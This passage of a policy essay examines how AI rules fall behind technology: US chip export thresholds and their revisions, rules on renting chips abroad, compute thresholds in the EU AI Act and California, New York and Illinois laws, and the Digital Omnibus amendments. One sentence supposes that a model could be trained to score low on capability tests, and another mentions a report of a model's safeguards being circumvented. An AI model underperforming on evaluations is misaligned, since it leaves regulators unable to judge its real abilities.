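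In October 2023 BIS dropped the interconnect condition and adopted two new measures. Total processing performance, or TPP, is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

where MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, and the 2 is there because each step counts as two operations. For the H100 on 16-bit numbers this is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824, the same score as before. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters, so for the H100 it is 15,824 / 814 = 19.4. Density was there to stop companies from splitting one powerful chip into several small ones that each stayed under the limit.

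A chip now needed a license if its total processing performance (TPP) was 4,800 or more, or if its TPP was 1,600 or more and its density (TPP per square millimeter) was 5.92 or more. A lower band required a license or at least advance notice for chips with a TPP of 2,400 or more and a density of 1.6 or more, or a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of 3.2 or more. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and an area of 814 square millimeters, so its density was 2.9. The lower band didn't cover it because its TPP was just under 2,400 and its density was just under 3.2.

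| Chip | TPP | Interconnect (GB/s) | Density | License for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | from October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 19.4 | from October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 19.4 | from October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | from April 2025 |

The 2023 measures went out of date in two ways, both familiar from the MTOPS years. First, they covered a consumer product, the RTX 4090 graphics card for video games, which has a TPP of about 5,285, and Nvidia made a slightly weaker version for China at about 4,707. Second, they did not limit memory speed, which often determines how quickly a chip can run a finished model. Running models became a much bigger use of chips after the rule came out. The H20 does 15% as much arithmetic as the H100, but its memory is larger and faster, at 4 terabytes a second against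 3.35.

### Reversals

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China, and the company took a charge of $4.5 billion. In July the government said it would grant the licenses, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, which has the same processor as the H100 but better memory, to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the government. The H200's total processing performance (TPP) is 6.7 times that of the H20, which the same administration had blocked eight months earlier.

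BIS put the H200 decision into a rule in January 2026. Officials would review license applications case by case, instead of presuming a refusal, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. By adding memory to its measures, BIS fixed the flaw that the H20 had exposed. One condition set a relative threshold, limiting a chip's sales to China to half of its sales in the United States. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, later pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

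The latest rule covers renting chips. A Chinese company that could not legally buy a chip could still rent one in a data center abroad, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. On November 16, 2026, BIS filed an interim final rule, a kind that takes effect before the public has commented, and it came into force three days later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes its main parts. Advanced chips need a license if they go into data centers that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Because BIS fears that buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand will pass the chips on, exports to those countries now need a license too, with an exception for American-owned customers.

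AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that data centers have until February 17, 2027 to get a license or cut off the affected customers. It also reports an estimate by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. That is about a million chips if each draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. Smuggling on anything like this scale would matter more than most adjustments to TPP.

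### The AI Diffusion Framework

The most ambitious AI chip rule never took full effect. The Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion in January 2025, a week before leaving office, and it would have applied worldwide. Eighteen close allies could have bought freely, countries under an arms embargo could have bought almost nothing, and most others would each have had an allocation for 2025 to 2027 of 790 million TPP (total processing performance), or about 50,000 H100s. A government could have doubled its allocation by signing a security agreement with Washington. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s would not have counted against the allocation, and approved data center companies could have imported chips beyond it.

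BIS stated the allocations in TPP, so a country would have used up its share with fewer chips as chips improved. An allocation of 790 million TPP covers roughly 20,000 of Nvidia's B200, the successor to the H200, at about 40,000 TPP each. But if the computing power of chips sold grows 2.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI found, a fixed allocation shrinks about sixfold as a share of annual sales between 2025 and 2027. A country would have been much more tightly restricted in 2027 than in 2025, without anyone deciding to tighten the limit.

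The framework's control on exporting model weights was designed to loosen whenever someone published the weights of a stronger model. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. The rule required a license to export the weights of closed models, which their developers do not publish, if training had used 10^26 operations or more. Several AI statutes use the same kind of threshold. But the rule exempted any closed model less powerful than the best model with published weights. If the best open model had used 3 × 10^26 operations and power were measured by training compute, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would not need an export license.

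This design is sensible because guarding weights does little good when anyone can download a better model. It would also have spared BIS from having to keep the limit up to date itself, which it failed to do with the MTOPS notification level. But a Chinese company could have loosened an American control by publishing a large model, and a very capable open model trained with little compute would not have moved the limit, because the limit was counted in operations.

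In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and promised a replacement. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* set out several forms the replacement could take, including controls aimed at smuggling centers in Southeast Asia and a stricter global system without tiers. The November 2026 rule, which lists four Southeast Asian countries, looks most like the smuggling controls. It came eighteen months after the announcement and left out model weights.

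### The order of June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The Brennan Center (2026) describes the order as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5.

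If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, export law treats the release as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog finds the theory strained when the government applies it to a chatbot. The controlled technology would be whatever the model might write for a foreign user. That output does not exist yet, and BIS has said that potential access is not a release. Commerce could in principle have put the models themselves on its list of controlled items, but the category that would have covered model weights was in the Diffusion Framework, which the administration had rescinded thirteen months earlier.

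Even the export-control category for model weights might not have helped, because people can use Fable 5 without receiving its weights. Chip rentals exposed the same weakness. Officials wrote export controls for things that cross a border, but much of AI's value reaches foreign users while the chips and weights stay where they are.

The order's one advantage over all the chip rules was that it used a power too general to contain a number that could go out of date. But nobody can tell in advance what that power covers, which makes it harder for a company to plan around than a bad threshold. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary because it followed a report that someone had got around a model's safeguards, and did not depend on formal testing or an agreed threshold. Two weeks later OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would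 first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited group of government-vetted organizations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

### Is frequent revision a sign of health?

Defenders of the chip controls can point out that BIS has corrected its rules faster than almost any other regulator. It needs no public comment period and can put a rule into force within days. They can add that Nvidia's workarounds are less powerful, since an H20 does far less arithmetic than an H100. They can also argue that mistakes matter less over time, because if sales of computing power grow 2.5-fold a year, one year's sales equal only about 6% of annual sales three years later.

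Critics answer that each correction followed a gap that buyers had already used.

| Gap | Open from | Closed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTOPS no longer ranked computers properly | 1995 | April 2006 | about 10 years |
| Clusters of uncontrolled computers | 1999 or earlier | never; officials raised the limit | |
| Chips with slowed interconnect | November 2022 | October 2023 | 11 months |
| H20 | early 2024 | April 2025, reopened in July | about a year |
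| Renting chips abroad | October 2022 | November 2026 | 4 years |

A new limit also does nothing about chips already delivered. DeepSeek released V3 fourteen months after BIS had ended new sales of the H800.

Critics and defenders of the controls are each partly right, because officials fixed small gaps quickly and large ones slowly. When only a number was wrong, or a chip had slipped just under a limit, officials fixed the rule in about a year once they wanted to. When the unit was wrong, or the rule controlled the wrong activity, the correction took four to ten years. In the drift formula, the revision time R is therefore short for changing a number and long for changing what the rule measures or controls. BIS can raise a limit by conceding only that time has passed, but replacing the unit required international negotiation and dealing with a measure that Congress had written into law.

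The number of revisions is weak evidence of whether the controls have kept up with chips, because many revisions had little to do with technology. Officials can also loosen the controls as quickly as they tighten them. Between April and December 2025, the US government blocked exports of the H20, allowed them, and then offered to allow the H200, though the chips themselves had not changed.

A better test is how far the best chip Chinese companies could buy lagged behind the best chip on sale anywhere. The H800 matched the H100's arithmetic speed, while the H20 had about a seventh of it. By January 2026 the leading chips had a TPP of about 40,000, roughly 2.5 times that of the H200, which Chinese companies could buy with a license. If the controls were meant to hold a steady lead, three years of revisions did not achieve that, and no rule stated how large the lead should be.

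## What happens to a computing-power threshold once it is written into law?

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all use training compute to decide which AI models face their strictest safety rules. The EU's limit is 10^25 operations, and the three states use 10^26. All four limits are in statutes, and in the three states only the legislature can change them. By contrast, American export officials could raise a chip limit in about a year when its only problem was that it was too low.

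### Why lawmakers count operations

Lawmakers worry about what a model can do, but they can't test a model before it exists. Its developer knows beforehand roughly how much computing power it will use, because it has to reserve the chips. The European Commission relied on this in its July 2025 guidelines. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or expecting to reach it.

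Training compute is also a fair guide to a model's ability. Epoch AI used benchmark scores alone to estimate the training compute of models for which it knew the true figure, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is accurate enough to tell a small model from a large one, but not to determine which side of the threshold a model falls on when it is close.

The EU set its limit just below the computing power used to train the leading models of the day, while the American limit was well above it. When EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, at least four models had already passed 10^25 operations, including GPT-4 at about 2.1 × 10^25. The American states' figure of 10^26 matches the one in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. No known model had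 used that many operations when the order was issued. The first that Epoch AI found was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, after President Trump had revoked the order. California put the same number into law with SB 53 in September 2025, and New York and Illinois followed.

### More models every year

Because training runs keep growing, a fixed limit covers more models each year. Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has 33 entries and runs to about mid-2025. Epoch reviewed releases from the large developers, benchmark leaderboards and the most downloaded open models, then estimated each candidate's training compute. It could not rule out that another 22 models also exceeded 10^25. Only 25 of the 33 have a numerical estimate, and two of those, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, are above 10^26.

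Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how the number of frontier AI models will grow. They expect the total computing used for AI to grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of a detailed estimate of 3.4 and the historical rate of 6.3. The detailed estimate gets three times the weight, a choice they call subjective. They assume that 40% of the computing goes into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divide this training compute among models of different sizes, using a pattern that was stable from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest one accounted for 90% of training compute.

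The weakest input is the share of each year's training compute that goes to the single largest run, which has mostly been between 10% and 50%. At most two developers can train at that scale if the share is 50%, and at most twenty if it is 5%.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that the largest training run will grow 4.6-fold a year, based on investment, chip prices and training time. It then estimates the sizes of other models from how sizes have historically been spread below the largest run. Epoch lowered its investment assumptions after finding that the first version implied unreasonable power demand in 2030.

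| Source | Date | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, count | mid-2025 | 33, possibly 22 more | 2 of the 25 with an estimate |
| Epoch AI, projection | start of 2027 | | about 30 (scenarios: 10 to 80) |
| Kumar and Manning, forecast | end of 2028 | 165 (90% interval: 103 to 306) | 81 (90% interval: 45 to 148) |
| Epoch AI, projection | 2030 | | 235 (scenarios: 61 to 528) |

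The forecasts agree fairly well. If Epoch's count grows at a steady rate between 2027 and 2030, it reaches about 118 at the end of 2028, which is inside Kumar and Manning's interval. But both forecasts use Epoch's database of notable models, which leaves out many smaller ones, so they would probably be wrong in the same direction.

Epoch's projections of how many models exceed the threshold may be too high. They implied about seventeen models above 10^26 operations by July 2026, when Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* put the number at only "a handful". However, the law firm did not list the models, and developers rarely publish their training compute.

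The growth matters because officials have to supervise these models. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began in August 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 165 models would mean between four and five per staff member. Some of those models will be outside EU law, for instance because their developers offer them only in China. But the forecast also leaves out companies that modify someone else's model and may take on duties of their own.

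Raising the threshold tenfold would help less than it sounds, because the computing power used in the largest training runs grows tenfold in about eighteen months. Epoch expects about as many models above 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2027 as it found above 10^25 in mid-2025. By the end of 2028, a threshold of 10^26 would cover about half as many models as one of 10^25.

### Capable models below the limit

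Meanwhile, developers are learning to get more ability out of each operation. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* uses an estimate that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 16 months. At that rate, four years after GPT-4 a developer could match it with an eighth of the computing, about 2.6 × 10^24 operations, well under both limits. The estimate is probably too slow for today's language models, because the price of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, faster than cheaper chips alone can explain.

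Distillation widens the gap because a small model trained on the output of a large one picks up much of the large one's ability in a far smaller training run. New York's original bill covered distilled models, according to the National Law Review's summary, but the final text does not mention them.

A developer can also use less computing power in training and more when the model is in use, by letting it reason at length before it answers. Epoch thinks that OpenAI's small reasoning models, o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, were probably trained with under 10^25 operations. Its list of models above that threshold includes Inflection-2, a 2023 model that is much weaker than o4-mini at mathematics and programming. A regulator who relied on the threshold alone would therefore supervise the weaker model and probably miss the stronger one. Under the states' laws, computing used for fine-tuning and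 reinforcement learning, which produces much of a reasoning model's skill, counts toward the threshold, but computing at the time of use does not.

California's legislators foresaw some of this. In findings reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they acknowledged that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

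The two trends call for opposite corrections. A limit meant for supervising the most advanced models should rise about as fast as the largest training runs. A limit meant to catch every model with some fixed dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen, should fall by a factor of about 1.7 a year on the 16-month estimate. The EU chose to supervise the most advanced models. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission must amend the limit when necessary to "reflect the state of the art". The case for lowering the limit gets little attention in the European debate, even though Article 51 lists algorithmic improvements as a reason for changing it.

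### Who can change the number

| Law | Limit | Who can change it | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | "When necessary", with no date |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | The legislature, advised by the Department of Technology | Advice due by January 1, 2027, then yearly |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | The legislature, advised by an office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly reports from January 2028 |
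| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 10^26 | The legislature, advised by the state emergency agency | Yearly reports from January 2029 |

The Commission uses a delegated act, which changes non-essential parts of a law without a new legislative procedure. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then have three months to object and can extend this period by another three. On paper, this is by far the fastest of the four procedures.

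The California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether and how to update three definitions: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists what the department must weigh, including federal and international thresholds. The department should also favor definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that tell a company before training starts whether the law will apply. This last criterion favors a computing limit over a capability test, because a company can plan its computing but can only guess at the resulting abilities. Outside verification is harder, as Epoch's 22 undecided models show.

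The department stopped taking public comments on June 1, 2026. California's register of required reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed nothing filed as of August.

Earlier California proposals gave regulators more power to change the definitions. *SB 1047*, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a state agency to update the bill's definition of a covered model by regulation every year. Early drafts of SB 53 let the Attorney General change the definitions by rule, but the final law leaves this to the legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. If legislators act on the first recommendations in 2027, an ordinary statute would take effect in January 2028, though a two-thirds vote could make the change immediate. At 4.5-fold growth a year, the largest training runs in January 2028 would use about 30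 times as much computing power as when Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025.

New York's original bill required both 10^26 operations and computing costs above $100 million, but the final version adopted California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Governor Hochul signed that version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The new office can write rules to carry out the law and can require more reporting, but nothing in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) expressly lets it change the definition. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, also copied the definition.

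When states share one definition, compliance is simpler, but the threshold is harder to change. If California's legislature changes it first, developers will face two definitions until the other states follow, and companies can cite that as a reason to keep the threshold as it is.

In all three states, the heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Growth in the number of models therefore matters less there than in the EU, because the new models can still come from the same few companies. Capable models below 10^26 matter more, because the duties to publish a safety framework, report on new models and report incidents cover only models above that limit. A developer owes none of these duties for a model below the limit, whatever its revenue and even if another of its models is above it.

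### The European dispute

The EU's threshold was already contentious before the duties for these models began in August 2025. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted to raise it to lighten the burden on local firms. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral, the leading French developer, used about 1.1 × 10^25 operations for its Large model and 2.1 × 10^25 for Large 2, so a threshold of 3 × 10^25 would have exempted both. Nine of the 25 models with an estimate were under 2 × 10^25, close enough to the existing threshold that estimation error could affect whether they count as above it.

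Outside experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, also supported revising the limit and giving companies a way to rebut the presumption that a model above it poses systemic risk. The Act already lets companies contest the presumption in exceptional cases. The Commission planned to brief the member states on September 18, 2025, and preferred to handle the question separately from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law.

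In October the Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's scientific service, announced six studies by outside experts on how to classify AI models. In one of them, *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend adjusting the limit through regular reviews and continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. The study carries a disclaimer that it may not reflect the Commission's views. The following month CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, objected to the type of rule rather than the size of the number, arguing that one-dimensional thresholds depart from the technological neutrality on which the Act was originally based.

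In February 2026 an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities and lowered the priority of work on the other criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). On April 9, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update and that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. The threshold was unchanged when the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the Commission has proposed a delegated act.

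If officials recognized the problem by July 2025, the revision has already taken seventeen months, even though the Commission can make the change on its own initiative. The procedure accounts for at most six months of any delay. The rest comes from deciding what the new threshold should be, and perhaps from reluctance to be seen loosening a safety rule under pressure from governments that want to protect their companies.

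### Alternatives to a fixed number

Kumar and Manning also model a relative threshold, which covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is 14 to 16 newly covered models each year from 2025 to 2028 (90% interval: 6 to 35), a workload that a regulator could staff for.

One company's decision can move a relative threshold for everyone. Grok-3 used about 4.6 × 10^26 operations, so its release would have raised such a limit to 4.6 × 10^25. Only six of the 25 models with an estimate on Epoch's list would still be covered, and GPT-4o would not be among them. The Diffusion Framework's moving limit had the same weakness. A model also does not become safer because someone else has trained a bigger one. If the largest runs grow 4.5-fold a year while the computing needed for a given ability falls 1.7-fold, a model that only just reaches the limit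 this year could be matched next year by one that uses less than a seventh of the computing needed to reach the new limit. A relative threshold therefore keeps the regulator's workload steady by no longer covering models with abilities that worried the regulator a year earlier.

Capability tests address the danger directly. One of the Joint Research Centre studies, in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, uses a statistical method called principal components analysis to reduce scores on a varied set of benchmarks to a few numbers that capture most of the differences between models. A regulator could then set a limit on those numbers, which would catch distilled models and small reasoning models regardless of how much computing power their training used. The main drawback is that a model can be tested only once it exists. A company with an incentive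 to score low could also train its model to do so. Benchmarks go out of date too, so someone would still have to revise the test.

Company size is easy to check, and the states already use it. Michigan's House Bill 4668 would drop the computing limit and cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation. A spending limit adjusts a little over time because a dollar buys more computing each year. The states' revenue limit would miss a well-funded company with nothing yet to sell. Another of the European studies, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, proposes counting how widely people use a model. That measure suits harms such as bias, which grow with the number of users, but not a cyberattack by a single group.

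The Commission may also designate individual models below 10^25, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of independent scientists (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*). Because designation does not depend on a number, it is the EU's best available answer to a capable small model. However, someone has to notice the model, and 36 people need time to build the case. Designation would also be less predictable for companies than a fixed threshold, though the Act lists criteria for it, unlike the American order of June 2026 against Anthropic's models.

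A computing limit is more useful for deciding which companies must test their models than for deciding which models are dangerous. SB 53 partly works this way, since it requires large developers above the limit to publish their own capability thresholds and explain how they assess them. When a limit is used to decide who must test, setting it too low causes some unnecessary testing, while setting it too high can leave a dangerous model untested. This is a reason to raise the limit cautiously, and to pair any increase with a power like the EU's to designate models below it.

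## Can AI statutes be revised in time?

A wrong number is the easiest fault to fix in a statute, because only the figure has to change. The European Union nearly adopted an AI law whose basic structure was wrong, which would have been harder to fix.

The European Commission's draft of April 2021 set duties according to the risk of each system's specific purpose, but ChatGPT, released in November 2022, has no single purpose. Its model can help with a medical diagnosis, which the draft treated as high-risk, but it can also write stories, or software whose risk depends on what the software does. Schrepel (2026) argues in *Adaptive Regulation* that no reading of the draft could have classified such a model. The European Parliament addressed this with a separate chapter for general-purpose models and reserved the strictest duties for the most capable.

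The EU institutions could make the correction only because they were still negotiating the Act nineteen months after the Commission proposed it. If they had worked as fast as they did on the 2026 amendments, which took about eight months, the 2021 draft would have become law before the end of 2021. Schrepel, who teaches law in Amsterdam, thinks its structure would then have become difficult to change. Nobody can prove that, since the EU can amend any of its laws, but the correction would have been slow. Even while the text was still open, the institutions did not agree on the new chapter until December 2023. If the Act had already been adopted, the Commission would first have had to draft and defend an amendment, conceding that its new law did not work.

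The Act's high-risk rules still depend on a system's "intended purpose", the use its provider describes in instructions, marketing and technical documents. AI agents again make this definition hard to apply, because a customer can give one almost any job. If an employer uses a general-purpose agent to rank applicants, the Act can treat the employer as the provider and give it a provider's duties, although it did not build the system and probably can't inspect it.

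### Eight laws and fourteen criteria

Schrepel assessed how well eight EU digital laws from 2022 to 2024 can adapt, using fourteen criteria that follow the steps of a revision. The laws are the AI Act and seven others on digital markets, online platforms, data sharing (two laws), computer chips, the resilience of financial firms' computer systems, and the security of connected products.

| Step | What Schrepel asks |
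|---|---|
| Monitoring | Must regulators collect data on the law's effects? Do the data arrive in real time? Can a computer process them? |
| Triggers | Does the law name indicators that call for a change? Does it set a review schedule? Is the review mandatory? |
| Adaptation | What procedure changes the law? Which parts can the Commission change by itself? Can core definitions change? Can the law become stricter, looser or both? |
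| Learning | Does some body have the job of proposing changes? Who may start a revision? Must officials consult outsiders? Must they assess the impact first? |

The laws are strongest on the early steps of revision. About three-quarters require some data collection on their effects, and nearly all schedule reviews, typically every three to five years. But only the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, requires anything like real-time monitoring, and only for the largest platforms. Only the AI Act and the Chips Act name indicators for judging whether the law works. Under all eight laws, only the Commission may start a revision, while national regulators and expert boards can only advise it.

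In *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, Schrepel (2025) compares AI laws to an immune system that detects an infection but produces no antibodies, because a review ends in a report that doesn't require any change. If the Commission lacks the staff, expertise or political will to act, the law stays the same whatever regulators have learned. He proposes keeping principles stable while technical rules change quickly, feeding data to regulators continuously, and letting several bodies start a review once a set threshold is met.

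Schrepel scored the design of these laws, most of which are too new to have a record of revision. The AI Act is among his best performers on indicators and learning institutions, yet the Commission has not updated the Act's computing threshold. The drafters of the eight laws did not freely choose the Commission's monopoly on proposing changes, because the EU treaties reserve most legislative proposals to it. Parliament and the Council can request a proposal but can't compel one. A statute could still require the Commission to answer a request from national regulators by a set date, which would partly achieve what Schrepel wants.

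### What the amended AI Act allows

Schrepel's essay makes two claims about the AI Act that the text does not support. He writes that Article 7 lets the Commission add uses to the high-risk list, called Annex III, but not remove them. Article 7(3) allows removal. He also writes that under Article 112(10) the Commission "may" propose amendments, but the provision requires it to propose them "if necessary". Both provisions appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the current Act.

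His broader point holds up better. The Commission may remove a use from the high-risk list only if it no longer poses significant risks and the removal doesn't reduce overall protection under EU law. Under Article 6, the Commission "shall" delete an exemption from the high-risk rules when reliable evidence shows that this is necessary to maintain protection, but it is only "empowered" to add one. The Commission's powers therefore mostly make the Act stricter, and a substantial loosening requires a new law.

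"Shall, if necessary" also creates a weak duty, because the Commission decides what is necessary. The same wording governs the computing threshold in Article 51. A duty with a deadline is much easier to enforce. An earlier EU law on biocides required the Commission to adopt criteria for hormone-disrupting chemicals by December 2013. The Commission missed the deadline, Sweden sued, and in 2015 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law. Even then, the criteria took until 2017. Under the 2026 amendments, the Commission must specify by August 2, 2027 which AI Act duties it will limit where product safety laws already provide equal protection.

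How quickly the Act can change depends on the part.

| Part of the AI Act | Required review | Means of change |
|---|---|---|
| Uses on the high-risk list | Yearly | Delegated act |
| Areas into which that list is divided | By August 2028, then every four years | New law |
| Banned practices | Yearly | New law |
| Transparency duties, such as labeling deepfakes | By August 2028, then every four years | New law |
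| Computing threshold for general-purpose models | No date | Delegated act |
| The Act as a whole, including its definition of AI | By August 2029, then every four years | New law |

The Commission can add a use only within an area already on the list, so covering a use in any other area requires a new law. Suppose a dangerous use appears in an unlisted area just after the 2028 review, and the Commission waits until the next review, in 2032, to propose that law. Passing it would then take at least eight months, going by the 2026 amendments, and 38 months if it took as long as the original Act. If the use grew by half each year, it would be about 7 to 18 times as common by the time the law arrived. The schedule permits this delay, though the Commission could propose a law at any time.

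Article 97 of the EU AI Act gives the Commission delegated powers to revise parts of the law for five years from August 1, 2024. The powers renew automatically for another five unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the period ends, and either can revoke them at any time. If either ended the powers, the computing threshold and the high-risk list would stay in force, but only a new law could change them. The yearly reviews of the high-risk list and the banned practices would also stop, because Article 112 ties them to the same period.

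### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the EU AI Act before most of it had started to apply. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on August 2, 2026 for stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and a year later for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

Legislators had wrongly assumed that Europe's standards bodies would finish technical standards in time to show companies how to comply. According to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the bodies missed both the April 2025 deadline and an extended one in August 2025. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) attributes the problem partly to member states, which were late in naming the authorities and testing bodies that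 the Act relies on. It estimates that the whole package would save between €297 million and €433 million in administrative costs.

The Commission responded by proposing that the high-risk duties begin once it had decided that standards or other support tools were ready, with six months' notice for stand-alone systems and a year's notice for products. If it never made that decision, the duties would begin on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for products. Tying the duties to that decision links them to the condition that makes compliance practical, whereas a fixed date relies on a prediction of when that condition will be met.

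Caroli (2025), in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, pointed out that a company that wanted more time would now have a reason to slow down the standards, which companies' experts help to write. Caroli, who had worked on the original negotiations for the Parliament, also noted that the standards are voluntary. A provider can show compliance in other ways, so late standards make the Act harder to follow but don't prevent it from applying. Missing national authorities do more harm, because without them nobody can enforce the rules.

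Parliament and the Council dropped the trigger and kept the backstop dates as fixed dates. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a statement on the final vote, cites legal certainty as a benefit of the new law. Parliament voted on June 16, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and the Council voted on June 29. The amendments, formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on July 27, six days before the original rules for stand-alone systems would have applied.

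The legislators gave up little by rejecting the trigger. It could only have brought the duties forward, since both designs had the same latest possible dates. Even if the Commission had declared the tools ready on the day the amendments took effect, the duties for stand-alone systems would have begun in late January 2027, about ten months before the fixed date. An early declaration was unlikely, because the first standard came out only in October 2026 and the rest were still in development. Rejecting the trigger also gave companies a date they could plan around and spared the Commission months of lobbying over whether the tools were ready.

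But a fixed date doesn't remove the incentive to delay. Legislators have already moved the date once because the standards were late, so companies may reasonably expect them to do it again. If a second postponement took as long to pass as the first, the Commission would have to propose it by about April 2027.

When the Commission announced the plan, experts and members of Parliament regretted the retreat from rules the EU had adopted only the year before, according to *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (Armangau, 2025). The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo takes nearly the opposite view in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time" instead of fixing the design. She objects that one set of standards must cover fields as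 different as health care and policing, and that too few testing bodies can assess a product under several laws at once. A company that couldn't comply in 2026 because a standard was missing may still be waiting for it in December 2027.

Raposo is right that postponing a deadline doesn't finish a standard, but delay is sensible when the standard is already being prepared. The amendments also made some substantive changes, including a ban, from December 2, 2026, on AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. Raposo welcomes this ban.

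The delay will also have effects after December 2027, because Article 111 exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin, until their providers significantly change the design. Postponing the rules by sixteen months therefore exempts the stand-alone systems that companies launch in those months. Systems meant for public authorities lose the exemption in August 2030, but the others can keep it indefinitely. The speed of AI development helps the regulator here, because a company that keeps its product competitive will soon have to redesign it and so lose the exemption.

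The Omnibus shows that the EU can amend a statute in eight months, less than half the time the Commission has already spent on the computing threshold, which it can change through a simpler procedure. The most likely reason is that the Omnibus had a deadline. If legislators had done nothing by August 2, 2026, companies would have faced rules they said they couldn't follow. The threshold has no comparable deadline. The Omnibus also gave industry relief it had asked for, so it is weak evidence that the EU could tighten the Act as quickly if a new danger appeared.

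### Preemption with an end date

The United States has no general AI statute to revise. Congress has instead debated whether to block state AI laws, and for how long. Blocking them, which is called preemption, limits later choices as much as a rule for companies does.

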